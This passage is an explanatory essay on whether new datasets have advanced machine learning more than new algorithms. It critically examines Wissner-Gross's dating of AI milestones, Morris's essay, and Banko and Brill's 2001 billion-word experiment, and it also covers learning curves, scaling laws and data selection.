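# Data before method: when a new dataset matters more than a new algorithm

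## What it means to put data before method

In machine learning, a program learns to do a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Most research in the field develops new algorithms, new model designs, or better ways to train models. *Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning* (2024) calls this methods-driven research and treats it as the mainstream. Some researchers think data should come first, because a new collection of examples has often advanced the field more than a new algorithm. Whether they are right depends on which meaning of "data first" they have in mind, and there are at least three.

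### The four parts of a project

A spam filter's data are examples, such as 50,000 emails that users have already sorted into spam and legitimate mail. Any such collection is a dataset, whether engineers use it to train a model, test one, or both.

Problem framing means choosing what a spam filter should predict and how to measure it. Nobody can measure spam directly, so the company might count an email as spam if the recipient reports it, or if the sender is on a list of known fraudsters. A newsletter that someone signed up for, got bored with and reported would be spam by the first definition but not the second. Improving the model won't settle which definition the company should use.

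The method covers the learning algorithm, the model's structure and the training procedure. An older method counts how often words like "prize" appear in each kind of mail, while a newer one trains a neural network on whole messages. Evaluation means the tests, metrics and comparisons that support a claim about how well the filter works. If nine emails in ten are legitimate, a filter that lets everything through is 90% accurate but useless, so the company needs to count missed spam and blocked legitimate mail separately. It should also test on mail from after the training period, since spammers change their tricks. A benchmark is a dataset with a fixed task and metric on which many teams compare their methods.

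Compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training (counted in FLOPs), is not one of the four. The omission is awkward because learning from more examples usually takes more compute, so a gain that seems to come from the data may come partly from the extra compute.

### Who puts data first

The full four-part ranking of data, problem framing, method and evaluation comes from chemistry. Cheng, Ser and colleagues (2024) set it out in *How to do impactful research in artificial intelligence for chemistry*, and report that their group thinks of the four "in order and in ranking". The paper accompanied a lecture by co-author Alán Aspuru-Guzik of the University of Toronto at a 2024 meeting on data-driven chemistry. Cooper (2024) also describes a hierarchy that starts with data in *Concluding remarks*, a summary of the meeting.

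Cheng and colleagues argue that a scientist without data cannot make progress at all, and that a publication offering a new method for old data will have less impact than the one that supplied the data "(and its ML application)". They draw this from experience and do not measure it. Because the earlier publication includes an ML application, it contributes a way of framing the problem and a first working model as well as a dataset. The comparison is therefore between opening a problem and improving on someone else's solution, which fits their advice elsewhere in the paper to aim to be first rather than best. They do not determine how much of the earlier publication's advantage comes from the data alone.

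Their hierarchy also applies only after a researcher has chosen a problem. They have three questions for making that choice: has anyone solved the problem before, does it matter to society, and is it remotely possible to attack? Putting data first, in this version, still means choosing a problem before collecting data.

In 2009, Eamonn Keogh, a data-mining researcher at the University of California, Riverside, taught a similar sequence in the tutorial *How to do good research, get it published in SIGKDD* (a data-mining conference): finding problems and data, then framing problems, then solving them. Problems and data share the first step because Keogh thinks it is best to search for them together. Later in the tutorial, the researcher should have a concrete, falsifiable research statement before getting the data, but may revise it after some early experience with the data, so the process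 is more of a loop than a ranking. Evaluation has no stage of its own, but part of it comes at the start, since one of Keogh's tests of whether a problem is worth taking up is whether it has a clear metric for success.

In *Ronny Kohavi advice for students and young researchers in DM*, Kohavi (2007) lists "work with real data" first among four recommendations, but the list is not a ranking. Papers that give the method lower priority don't always put data first either. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) starts from the problem, and *Position* (2026) starts from the idea.

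### Sequence, effort and impact

The sequence claim, that data come first in the order of work, is the weakest of the three and hard to dispute, since nobody can train an email filter without emails. Simply Statistics' *The Law and Order of Data Science* (2018) points out that data scientists often start from records that somebody else collected for another purpose, so their first job is to find out how those records came about. The order of the steps doesn't show which matters more. Real World Data Science's *Keeping the Science in Data Science* (2025) says that data come first but that science is "no less important". Similarly, Cheng and colleagues put evaluation last but call the choice of metrics vital, because later researchers will probably adopt the same ones.

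The effort claim is about where to spend time and money. Cheng and colleagues have committed to a multi-year programme of self-driving laboratories, in which software plans experiments and robots run them, because they consider data "the ultimate resource". They tell students and postdocs not to fall in love with new methods, and to use an older one wherever it does the job. Keogh gives a good example of why. In 2009 a group tried to tell crops apart using satellite measurements of how green each field was over time, but could not get a sophisticated technique for matching such curves to work. Keogh found that adding up each field's readings and checking whether the total passed 2,700 separated tomatoes from cotton perfectly in the ten examples on the slide.

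Still, the crop story shows only that effort on the method would have been wasted there, not that more data would have helped. The best use of a team's next month depends on what it already has. A company with 50,000 well-sorted emails and a crude word counter should probably work on its model, but one with 200 emails probably shouldn't. Cheng and colleagues suggest as rules of thumb that classical methods still do best on small datasets, and that generative models (which produce new examples instead of labels) tend to work on unfamiliar cases once a dataset passes roughly 10,000 examples. "Data before method" seems to me too strong as a universal rule about effort, but it looks sound as a corrective for people who reach for a new algorithm by habit.

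The impact claim, the boldest, is about which kind of contribution moves the whole field most. Its plausibility depends on reuse, since hundreds of groups can build on a dataset once it is public. In 2003 Keogh spent two days filming a student's movements in front of a green screen. Keogh used the recordings in at least a dozen papers, and other researchers used one dataset derived from them in well over 100 more. But this is a single case, which Keogh chose to persuade an audience that making data is worth the trouble.

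### What one dataset does

A dataset can matter so much partly because it serves several purposes. Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020), in *Data and its (dis)contents*, describe datasets as the basis of the models people build, the main means of comparing those models, and an influence on which problems the field pursues. *Datasets*, a textbook chapter, divides these roles into six, but three are enough for judging whether to put data before method.

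A training dataset supplies the examples from which a model learns. The Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of English text from 22 sources, is one such dataset. In pre-training, engineers train a model on one large dataset before adapting it to a different task for which they have fewer examples.

A dataset can be a shared test that lets researchers who don't know each other compare results. In the mid-1980s, American funders had grown wary of artificial intelligence because its results had fallen short of what was promised. Charles Wayne, a manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, got speech recognition funded by tying it to common datasets and regular scoring. One of these datasets was TIMIT, which contains about five hours of speech from 630 people reading ten sentences each. Researchers who had objected to being tested twice a year ended up testing themselves every hour. The datasets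 gave them feedback, which would have been useful even if no one had trained a model on the data.

Third, a dataset defines the problem. The Adult dataset holds nearly 50,000 records from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Whoever picked that threshold framed the problem for everyone who has used the data since. Almost all the women and Black people in the records fall below it, so a standard model looks more accurate for them (nearly 93% and 91%) than overall (about 85%), the reverse of the usual pattern. Researchers who use Adult to study bias inherit this oddity. The ranking's top two places are therefore hard to separate, because a new labeled dataset already contains a framing.

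### Measuring impact, and dividing the credit

Researchers compare contributions using several measures of impact, each with a weakness. The obvious one is accuracy, but an accuracy score applies only to a particular test. When Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of two famous image benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could, every model did worse, by an amount equal to about five years of progress. The models' ranking hardly changed, as *Datasets* stresses, so comparisons between models on one test are more reliable than the scores themselves. A second measure is compute saved. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which an improvement cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If better training emails let the filter match its old score with half the operations, the gain is 2. This measure is useful because it puts data and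 methods on one scale.

Citations are easy to count but hard to interpret. The 1998 paper that introduced MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, has more than 30,000 of them, but its purpose was to demonstrate a neural-network method, and a citation does not show whether the citing author was referring to the dataset or the method. Uptake, the number of people who use a dataset or method, can reflect habit. Keogh complains that the vast majority of papers on recognising shapes used the same dataset, on which success amounted to telling Mickey Mouse from a spoon. *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012) makes a similar complaint about the UCI archive, a public store of standard datasets. It describes the archive's influence on the field as tremendous but argues that the datasets have lost their connection to the experts and users they came from.

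Even with a perfect measure, it is hard to divide credit between a dataset and a method. The Netflix Prize, a contest that ran from 2006 to 2009, gave entrants about 100 million film ratings and asked them to predict the missing ones. Many entrants used matrix factorisation, which explains ratings by a few hidden traits of films and viewers. Researchers had proposed using it for films by 1998, though people often credit the contest with discovering that it works well for recommendations. The contest added a credible dataset and a public leaderboard on which the old method visibly won. In chemistry, by contrast, better methods followed a new dataset. The Open Catalyst Project published a dataset, much larger than earlier ones, for predicting how molecules bind to metal surfaces. Between 2020 and 2023, better model designs raised the success rate on one task from 1% to 14%, and Cheng and colleagues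 say the dataset motivated people to develop those designs.

Invented numbers make the difficulty plain. Suppose a spam filter scores 60 out of 100 with old data and an old method, and engineers test every combination:

| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| **Old data** | 60 | 62 |
| **New data** | 70 | 85 |

The total gain is 25 points. The new data alone add 10 and the new method alone adds 2. The other 13 appear only when the two are combined, so neither deserves more credit for them than the other. The combination may help because the new method needs more examples than the old dataset held.

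The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, is one way to divide a joint result like this. It averages each cause's added effect over all the orders in which the causes could be added. If the data come first, they add 10 points and the method then adds 15. If the method comes first, it adds 2 and the data then add 23. Averaging gives the data (10 + 23) / 2 = 16.5 points and the method (15 + 2) / 2 = 8.5, which sum to 25. Each gets what it achieved alone plus half of the shared 13. The even split is a fair convention, not a deeper fact about what each deserved. The result also depends a little on the scale. The data get 66% of the credit in points, but 62% if one counts proportional cuts in the error rate, which falls from 40 to 15.

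A more common tool is the ablation, an experiment that removes or swaps one component to measure what it contributed. The finished filter loses 23 points when the old data is put back and 15 when the old method is put back. These losses add up to 38 points, more than the total improvement of 25, because both include the 13 points that depend on having the new data and the new method together. A team that ablates only one component can therefore truthfully credit it with all 13 of those points, reporting that the method was worth 15 or that the data was worth 23.

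This comparison requires a score for every combination of old and new components. Three components require eight systems, and Keogh cites a forecasting paper that combined three techniques, with more than 15 parameters, and left readers unable to tell which of them had produced the improvement. For a historical breakthrough, observers may have only the scores in the order they were achieved, so the credit each change seems to deserve depends on which came first. If the new data arrived years before the new method, scores rose from 60 to 70 to 85, and the method looks like the bigger step. If the method had come first, scores would have risen from 60 to 62 to 85, and the same method would have looked like a failure until the new data arrived.

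## The argument from the dates of AI breakthroughs

The dates when datasets and methods appeared are a poor guide to how much credit each deserves, but for famous breakthroughs they are often the easiest evidence to find. Alexander Wissner-Gross, a scientist and entrepreneur, used them to argue for the importance of data in *Datasets Over Algorithms*, published in 2016 by the online magazine Edge. Edge had asked its contributors for the most interesting recent scientific news, and Wissner-Gross answered that datasets might be what limits progress towards human-level AI.

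### Six milestones

Wissner-Gross took six of the most publicised AI advances of the previous thirty years and counted how many years before each one its core algorithm was published and its main dataset became available.

| Year | Advance | Algorithm | Age in years | Dataset | Age in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Human-level recognition of spontaneous speech | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts | 3 |
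| 1997 | IBM's Deep Blue beats chess champion Garry Kasparov | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| 2005 | Google translates Arabic and Chinese into English | Statistical machine translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion words and word fragments from web and news pages | 0 |
| 2011 | IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg and similar sources | 1 |
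| 2014 | Google's GoogLeNet recognises objects almost as well as people | Convolutional neural network | 25 | ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs | 4 |
| 2015 | Google DeepMind matches people at 29 Atari games | Q-learning | 23 | Arcade Learning Environment | 2 |
| | **Mean** | | **18.2** | | **2.7** |

On average, the algorithms were nearly seven times as old as the datasets. Wissner-Gross rounds the mean ages to eighteen and "less than three" years, which gives a ratio of about six. He suggests that good algorithms often lie unused in the literature until a large, high-quality dataset shows what they can do. If so, he argues, giving priority to datasets might speed up breakthroughs by an order of magnitude.

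### From short gaps to bottlenecks

A breakthrough can't happen until everything it needs exists, so the last ingredient to arrive is the one that delayed it. Identifying that ingredient requires a complete list, and Wissner-Gross did not count the years for hardware.

The omission matters most for Deep Blue. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who helped to build the machine, explain in *Deep Blue* that their team used the grandmaster games through an "extended book", which gave a bonus of at most half a pawn to moves that strong players had favoured in the same position. They had introduced it in a predecessor machine in 1991, so the Deep Blue that lost to Kasparov in February 1996 already had it. Before the rematch in May 1997 they designed a new chess chip, raised the number of chips from 216 to 480, and increased the number of board features the machine could recognise from about 6,400 to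 over 8,000. The new version, which examined 126 million positions a second on average in its longer searches, won the rematch. Campbell and colleagues call the search and the evaluation of positions critical, and list the extended book among the other factors. If the most recent changes get the credit, it goes to the chips and the evaluation function, which were at most fifteen months old.

Wissner-Gross also looked only at six successes, which don't show how many datasets led to nothing, or how many tasks had good data for years but no adequate method. A fairer test would list datasets and algorithms as they appeared and follow all of them forward. Using milestones adds another bias because many of them are scores on a public test, and nobody could do well on ImageNet before ImageNet existed. Researchers tend to work on a popular test until somebody beats it and then move on. So the gap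 between dataset and breakthrough partly measures how long a challenge lasts, even where the dataset's main contribution was to set the target.

The promised speed-up doesn't follow either. Wissner-Gross counts from the date a dataset became available, which leaves out the years people spent collecting it. And if datasets arrived sooner, many breakthroughs would be held up by the lack of a method or a faster computer instead.

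Two of the six rows have problems of their own. The Atari "dataset" is software rather than a collection of examples. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced this software, which lets a program play games written for a 1977 console and reports the screen and the score. The learner makes its own examples by playing, as many as its computer has time for. Bellemare and colleagues tried a traditional learning algorithm on 55 games, using hand-designed descriptions of the screen. It beat simple baselines, such as pressing buttons at random, in 40 of them, but they thought much more work remained. DeepMind's system played on the same platform. By 2015 the learner had changed, with a deep neural network replacing the hand-designed descriptions, and so had the compute used to train it. The environment contributed a benchmark and a way of framing the problem.

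The speech row has the wrong date, at least for spontaneous speech. The *Wall Street Journal* recordings are of people reading aloud. Conversation is harder because people hesitate and correct themselves, and it was 2016 before *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues) reported a system that matched professional transcribers on recorded phone calls. On calls between strangers, its error rate was 5.8%, against 5.9% for the transcribers. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), from a rival team, measured human performance again and concluded that parity on those calls was attainable but not yet achieved. Whichever team was right, the phone calls were not new, since researchers had collected them in the 1990s and early 2000s. The most recent set was about eleven years old.

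Xiong and colleagues' results also allow a more direct comparison of data and method than dates do, because they tested one of their models with more and less training speech and with different language models (the part that judges which word sequences are likely). Whether data or method mattered more depended on the test. On calls between strangers, going from 300 to 2,000 hours of speech cut the error rate from 10.0% to 8.6%, while a better language model cut it to 7.7%. On calls between friends and relatives, the extra speech helped more, cutting the error rate from 19.2% to 14.8%, while the better language model cut it only to 17.0%.

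### How the dating rule sets the ratio

A deeper problem is that Wissner-Gross dates algorithms and datasets by different rules. He dates an algorithm from its earliest published ancestor, but a dataset from the version the winning team used. He counts Watson's documents as one year old because they were updated in 2010, although they included Wikipedia, which opened in 2001, and Project Gutenberg, which opened in 1971. He counts GoogLeNet's algorithm as 25 years old because convolutional networks date from 1989, although *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced a new design, Inception.

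The new designs mattered a lot. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), every group in the annual ImageNet contest trained on the same images, and the winning error rate still fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 6.7% in 2014. A trained person who took the test for *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) got about 5.1% wrong. Since the images stayed the same, the improvement had to come from better methods and more compute.

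One can defend counting only the latest version of a dataset, but the same defense applies to algorithms. The Wikipedia of 2001 would have been little use to Watson, and a network from 1989 would have been little use on ImageNet.

Some newer milestones show how much the rule matters. OpenAI's GPT (2018) was one of the first language models to use the Transformer, a network design from 2017, and it was trained on BookCorpus, a 2015 collection of self-published books. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's 2020 program for predicting protein shapes, was trained on the Protein Data Bank, which has gathered known structures since 1971. The table gives their ages and those of three earlier milestones under both rules. For GPT and AlphaFold 2, the earliest ancestor is backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, which became widely known in 1986.

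| Milestone | Algorithm: earliest ancestor | Algorithm: version used | Dataset: first version | Dataset: version used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, 2014 | 25 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Atari, 2015 | 23 | 2 | 38 | 2 |
| Conversational speech, 2016 | 27 | 0 | 24 | 11 |
| GPT, 2018 | 32 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | 34 | 0 | 49 | 2 |
| **Mean** | **28.2** | **0.6** | **23.8** | **4.4** |

Wissner-Gross's rule compares the first column with the last, which makes the algorithms 6.4 times as old as the datasets, close to the original result. If both are dated from their earliest version, the algorithms and datasets are almost equally old (28.2 years and 23.8). If both are dated from the version used, the datasets are about seven times as old as the algorithms. Some of these dates are debatable, especially the 1977 console as the start of the Atari "dataset", but the ratio depends far more on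 the rule than on any single row.

The best support for Wissner-Gross's idea that good algorithms can lie unused comes from the ImageNet contest. Nobody entered a deep neural network in 2010 or 2011, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019). In 2012 the only such entry, AlexNet, won. Three pioneers of the field later recalled that most computer-vision researchers had largely abandoned convolutional networks before then. In this case, an old idea needed a large dataset and better hardware before people took it seriously. The example is clear, but a single case can't show how often this happens.

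### Morris's four breakthroughs

In 2025 the AI researcher Jack Morris made a similar case without counting years, in an essay that Freethink reprinted as *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*. Morris picks out four breakthroughs behind today's language models and ties each to a source of data that nobody had used at scale before. AlexNet learned from ImageNet. The Transformer, and the models BERT and GPT that followed in 2018, learned from web text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Morris dates to OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022, learns from people's judgements of what good text is. Reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, learn from verifiers, programs such as calculators and compilers that check a model's output automatically.

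Morris argues that the methods were old. Language models still train on an objective that goes back to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s, and the reinforcement learning goes back to 1992. Morris is again dating methods by their earliest ancestors, which would make GPT's algorithm about seventy years old. But Morris dates human feedback too late, since researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had already used human preferences to train programs on Atari games and simulated robots in 2017.

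Most of the data sources on the list were old too. Compilers have existed since the 1950s, the web was well over twenty years old in 2018, and people have always been able to rate a piece of writing. Only ImageNet was recent. Morris writes that AlexNet "unlocked" ImageNet and that Transformers "unlocked" the web, which gives the methods a good deal of credit, because it implies that the data was no use until a suitable method existed. Human ratings and verifiers also fit the heading of problem framing at least as well as that of data, because in both cases developers chose a new measurable quantity to stand for a good answer.

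Morris would reply that the particular method hardly mattered, because without AlexNet or the Transformer another design would have done the job. For AlexNet this is plausible but not obvious. Its error rate was 16.4%, about ten percentage points below the runner-up's on the same task. By 2014, however, nearly all the entries were deep networks, so other groups could clearly build them once they had seen one win. How long they would have taken without that example is unknown.

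*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares the Transformer with the LSTM, the older design that Morris names as a possible substitute. An LSTM reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory, while a Transformer can relate every word in a passage directly to the others. The team trained both at a range of sizes on web text, tuned the learning rate for each, and measured how much compute each needed to predict text equally well. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute at a modest level of performance and 29 times as much at a better level. Extrapolating to the compute developers were using in 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

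So an LSTM might have learned from the web, but the extra computation it needed would have grown with the scale of training, and scale was the reason for using the web. The estimate is uncertain. The models were small, with no more than 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and Gundlach and colleagues accept that better tuning might narrow the gap, since few people have studied how to scale up LSTMs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives a much lower figure, a sevenfold gain equal to nearly two years of the field's progress, though Gundlach and colleagues quote sixtyfold from the same work.

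The experiment also partly supports Morris, because most of the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, such as different activation functions and learning-rate schedules, cut the compute needed by less than half. Scepticism about new ideas therefore seems right for most of the ideas tested, but wrong for the one that Morris's second breakthrough depends on.

More specifically, Morris cites researchers who spent a year or so adjusting a model without the Transformer's attention mechanism until it equalled BERT on the same data. The work appears to be *Pretraining Without Attention* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2022). It replaced attention, which relates words to one another, with a state-space model, which mixes information along the text in a fixed pattern. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the simple replacement averaged 77.2, against 83.3 for the paper's own BERT.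 The new model reached 83.3 only with gating, which lets one signal scale another. Earlier models without attention had done worse, and one that relied on recurrent networks scored 68.7. Researchers did find a substitute for attention, but it came five years after the Transformer.

Morris concludes from the tie that a dataset limits how much any model can learn from it. Such a limit must exist, but a tie between two models doesn't show that either has reached it. The score of Wang and colleagues' gated model rose from 83.3 to 85.8 with longer training. On ImageNet, the winning error kept falling after 2014, to 2.25% in 2017, with the same training images.

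These measurements also bear on a suggestion in Wissner-Gross's essay that the algorithms and hardware of the time might already be enough for machines to write long compositions and pass standardised exams within a few years, if trained on the right data. Machines now do both, but mostly with Transformers, which were published after the essay, and with far more compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, or nearly 20,000-fold over seven years.

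Morris predicts that the next breakthrough will come from a new source of data, perhaps video or robots. People upload about 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, and Google owns YouTube. Morris expected Google to start training on this video as soon as models became efficient enough or computers powerful enough. So the data already existed, and training on them had to wait for a better method or more compute.

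## The billion-word experiment of 2001

Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft Research trained several methods on different amounts of data for *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001). They wanted a better grammar checker and had limited time, so they tested what existing algorithms could do with far more text before trying to invent a new one.

### Choosing between *then* and *than*

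The task is to fill a gap in a sentence by choosing from a small set of words that people often confuse, such as *to*, *two* and *too*. For most language tasks, people have to label the training examples by hand, for instance by marking each word as a noun or a verb. Here no one has to add labels, because the writer has already chosen the correct word. For example, blanking out *than* in a well-edited sentence such as "the dog is bigger than the pony" gives a training example with a known answer.

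Banko and Brill collected a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts, literature and other prose, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this task. They trained each program on a million words, then five million, and so on up to the full billion. At each size they drew sentences from all the sources, so that the training sets would differ only in size. They tested the programs on a million words from the *Wall Street Journal* that were not in the training text, and averaged accuracy over ten sets of easily confused words, such as *principal* and *principle*.

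They compared four learning algorithms. Naive Bayes counts how often each nearby word occurs with each candidate and combines the counts as if the nearby words were independent. The perceptron and winnow give every clue a weight and adjust the weights after each mistake. The perceptron adjusts them by adding, and winnow by multiplying. The memory-based learner is little more than a table of counts. It looks up which candidate appeared most often between the same two neighbouring words. If that pair is new, it uses only one neighbour, and if that fails too, it chooses the most common candidate.

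### What a comparison at one size hides

Banko and Brill plotted learning curves, which show how a learner's accuracy on new examples changes as its training set grows. With the amount of text on a logarithmic scale, the curves were nearly straight up to a billion words, so each tenfold increase in text raised accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. Accuracy on *then* and *than* rose from 96.2% with a million words to 98.8% with a billion, which removed about two thirds of the errors. Accuracy on *among* and *between* rose from 81.8% to 90.2%, which removed nearly half.

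Researchers at the time usually compared learners on a million words or fewer. In a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, Banko and Brill found that the worst of five learners, given about 20 million words, beat the best one given a million. The memory-based learner went from among the best at a million words to the worst at a billion, probably because it uses only the two neighbouring words, which helps when examples are scarce but hurts once there are enough to learn from wider context. Someone who compared the learners only at a million words might well have picked the one that would do worst with more text.

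The benefit of combining learners also depended on the size of the training set. Having three learners vote on each answer beat any single learner on very small sets, but it added little beyond a million words and reduced accuracy on the largest sets. The learners had started to make the same mistakes. For a sample pair, the share of one learner's errors that the other got right fell from 26% at a million words to 16% at a billion. A test of voting on only a small corpus would have shown a real improvement that disappeared with more data.

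A learning curve can be misleading if it stops too early. When Banko and Brill trained the Winnow algorithm on up to a million words and plotted the result on a linear scale, the curve seemed to flatten. Any curve that gains a fixed amount from every tenfold increase in data looks this way on such a scale.

Learning curves cross on other tasks too. In *The Shape of Learning Curves*, Viering and Loog (2021) describe a comparison of logistic regression, a simple model, with decision trees, a more flexible one, on 36 datasets. The curves crossed on 15 of them, with logistic regression ahead on small samples and the trees ahead on large ones. For *LCDB 1.1* (2025), Yan, Mohr and Viering measured learning curves for 28 learners on up to 265 datasets, mostly tables of records. About 14% of the curves broke the usual pattern, in which performance keeps improving but by less and less, some because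 the learner got worse with more data.

### Spending on algorithms or on text

Banko and Brill suggested that the field reconsider how it divided time and money between developing algorithms and developing corpora (collections of text). They also recommended less emphasis on comparing learning algorithms on small datasets. They noted that their evidence covered only one task.

The amount of data varied a thousandfold, but the methods were only a handful of simple learners, which Banko and Brill ran without tuning in the companion paper, so a wider choice of methods might have made a bigger difference. Banko and Brill also looked at a sample of the errors that winnow still made after training on a billion words. In 57% of them, the useful clue was a word that had never appeared in the training text, so more text might help. In 42%, the nearby words did not settle the answer, and more text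 would not help unless the program could use other information.

James Curran and Miles Osborne replied directly a year later in *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*. They counted words in 1.145 billion words of news and checked how soon each word's frequency settled. For very common words such as *the*, the estimate after five million words was within about 10% of the final figure. The estimate for *tightness*, which occurs 2,652 times in the collection, had still not settled as the count approached a billion, because the word was rare until it suddenly became popular. Curran and Osborne concluded that very large corpora call for more work on models. Their result doesn't contradict Banko and Brill's curves, since they measured word frequencies and left the articles in their original order, whereas Banko and Brill mixed their sources. But it shows that some errors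 come from a model's assumptions, in this case that words occur independently of one another.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira extended the case for data to much of language processing and beyond, arguing that "simple models and a lot of data trump more elaborate models" trained on less. They attribute the success of machine translation and speech recognition to the huge numbers of examples with answers that people create every day by translating documents and captioning broadcasts. People don't routinely mark the grammar of sentences, so a program that does this depends on experts to label examples, which is slow and expensive. They advise looking for data that already exist.

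Some tasks may require a minimum amount of data before a method works well. James Hays and Alexei Efros wrote a program that removes an unwanted object from a photograph and fills the hole with a piece of another photograph. The same algorithm worked poorly with thousands of photographs to choose from and quite well with millions.

The slogan about simple models compares a simple method that has a lot of data with an elaborate method that has little. It leaves out an elaborate method with a lot of data, which was the best combination in the spam-filter example and is the one language models have since used. Halevy and colleagues advised against abstract representations that match no word or phrase, because they are hard to learn and lose information, but today's models learn such representations from web text. Halevy and colleagues did allow for this, writing that a trillion words of text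 might be enough to model some tasks completely if researchers could work out how to extract the model.

### Shrinking returns

If every tenfold increase in text adds the same number of points to accuracy, each step takes ten times as much new text as the one before. Going from a million words to ten million takes nine million more, while going from 100 million to a billion takes 900 million more. Accuracy also can't keep rising this way indefinitely, because it can't exceed 100%.

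Many researchers instead describe learning curves with a power law, in which the error is *a* × *n*^(−*b*), where *n* is the number of examples and *b* sets how fast the error falls. Viering and Loog report that Hestness and colleagues found values of *b* from 0.07 to 0.35 across translation, language, image and speech tasks. The value depended mostly on the kind of task, while the choice of network mainly changed *a*. Halving the error takes about 7 times as much data when *b* is 0.35 and about 20,000 times as much when *b* is 0.07.

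If a better method cuts *a*, and so the error, by 10%, matching that gain with the old method would take 1.35 times the data in the steep case and 4.5 times in the flat case. The more slowly a learner improves with data, the more data it takes to match a given improvement in method. Viering and Loog caution, though, that few of these studies tested whether another formula would fit as well.

In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017), Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues ran a much larger test on images. They pre-trained networks on 300 million photographs that Google had labeled automatically, with about 20% of the labels wrong, and then tested the networks on other tasks, such as finding objects in a scene. On that task the networks scored 34.3 out of 100 after pre-training on ImageNet's 1.2 million images and 36.7 after pre-training on the 300 million. Across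 10, 30, 100 and 300 million images, performance grew roughly logarithmically, as Banko and Brill had also found. They concluded that "modest performance improvements are still possible for exponential increases of the data".

Some of that gain came from compute. Sun and colleagues trained for four passes on each subset, so the network with 300 million images got 30 times as much training as the one with 10 million. Training longer helped even when the images stayed the same, raising the score from 35.0 after 1.3 passes through the 300 million to 36.8 after four. The method also mattered. The extra images added about 3 points for a network with 152 layers but only 1.87 for one with 50.

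Quality also made up for quantity to some extent. On the same object-finding task, training on 30 million of the automatically labeled images gave a score of 31.9, while 150 passes through ImageNet's 1.2 million images, whose labels people had checked, gave 34.5. Google later assembled a set of nearly 3 billion images, and *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that it produced a better model than the older set of 300 million did, even before training had gone through the older set once. At that point both models had trained on the same number of images without repeats, so the number of images can't explain the difference. The newer images or their labels were probably better.

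### Choosing examples instead of adding them

Few tasks come with free labels, so Banko and Brill estimated the cost of having people check the part of speech of each word in a billion-word corpus. At five seconds a word, plus time for corrections, it came to $15 million. The estimate fell to $2 million if software could find exactly the words that an automatic tagger had got wrong, and to $200,000 if each correction also fixed ten errors. The lower figures assumed tools that did not exist, so making data affordable depended partly on new methods.

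Banko and Brill also tried to use fewer human labels. They trained ten naive Bayes classifiers on different samples of a million labeled words, ran them on new text, and added the answers on which all ten agreed to the training set as labels. Some of these labels repeated the classifiers' own mistakes. Accuracy on *among* and *between* rose from 81.8% to 83.4% with 10 million extra words but fell back to 82.5% with 500 million, far below the 90.2% reached with a billion correctly labeled words.

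The ten versions were more useful for choosing which examples to label. Banko and Brill picked half of the new examples at random and half from those on which the versions disagreed most. For the same number of labels, this worked better than choosing all the examples at random, and it worked better still when they could choose from 100 million words instead of 5 million. An earlier attempt that took only the most uncertain examples had failed because the sample had too many hard cases.

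In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) show mathematically that, when data are plentiful and the labels are accurate, a simple classifier does better with a small set of hard examples than with all the data. In the other cases they compare, with few examples or poor labels, using all the data is best. They also trained image classifiers on labels produced by another model. Keeping the easy examples worked better when that model had learned from only 160,000 images, and keeping the hard ones worked better when it had learned from 1.2 million.

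Dohmatob and colleagues apply the idea to a result in mathematics. A language model that scored 16.5% on a 2024 American school competition reached 53.3% after further training on 59,000 examples, and 56.7% after training on just 1,000 of them, chosen for quality and difficulty. The competition has only 30 questions, so the difference was one question. Still, the other 58,000 examples produced no measurable gain on the test. The model had already learned from a vast amount of text, however, which the 1,000 examples did not replace. More data still helped on the hardest questions. In a separate study, scores on these rose from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 64.9% with a million.

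Choosing which training examples to keep is difficult. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher et al., 2022) tested ten ways of scoring images for this purpose, and most did poorly, except those that needed the most compute. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) found that methods that score each example usually do worse than random selection when they keep 30% of the data or less.

In choosing among differently filtered versions of web text, developers of language models now face a problem similar to the one Banko and Brill found with learners. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) warns that the ranking of training datasets often changes as models get bigger, so the best text for a small model may not be the best for a large one. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) warns that the best number of times to repeat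 a scarce kind of text may also change with model size.

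## ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and the image recognition breakthrough of 2012

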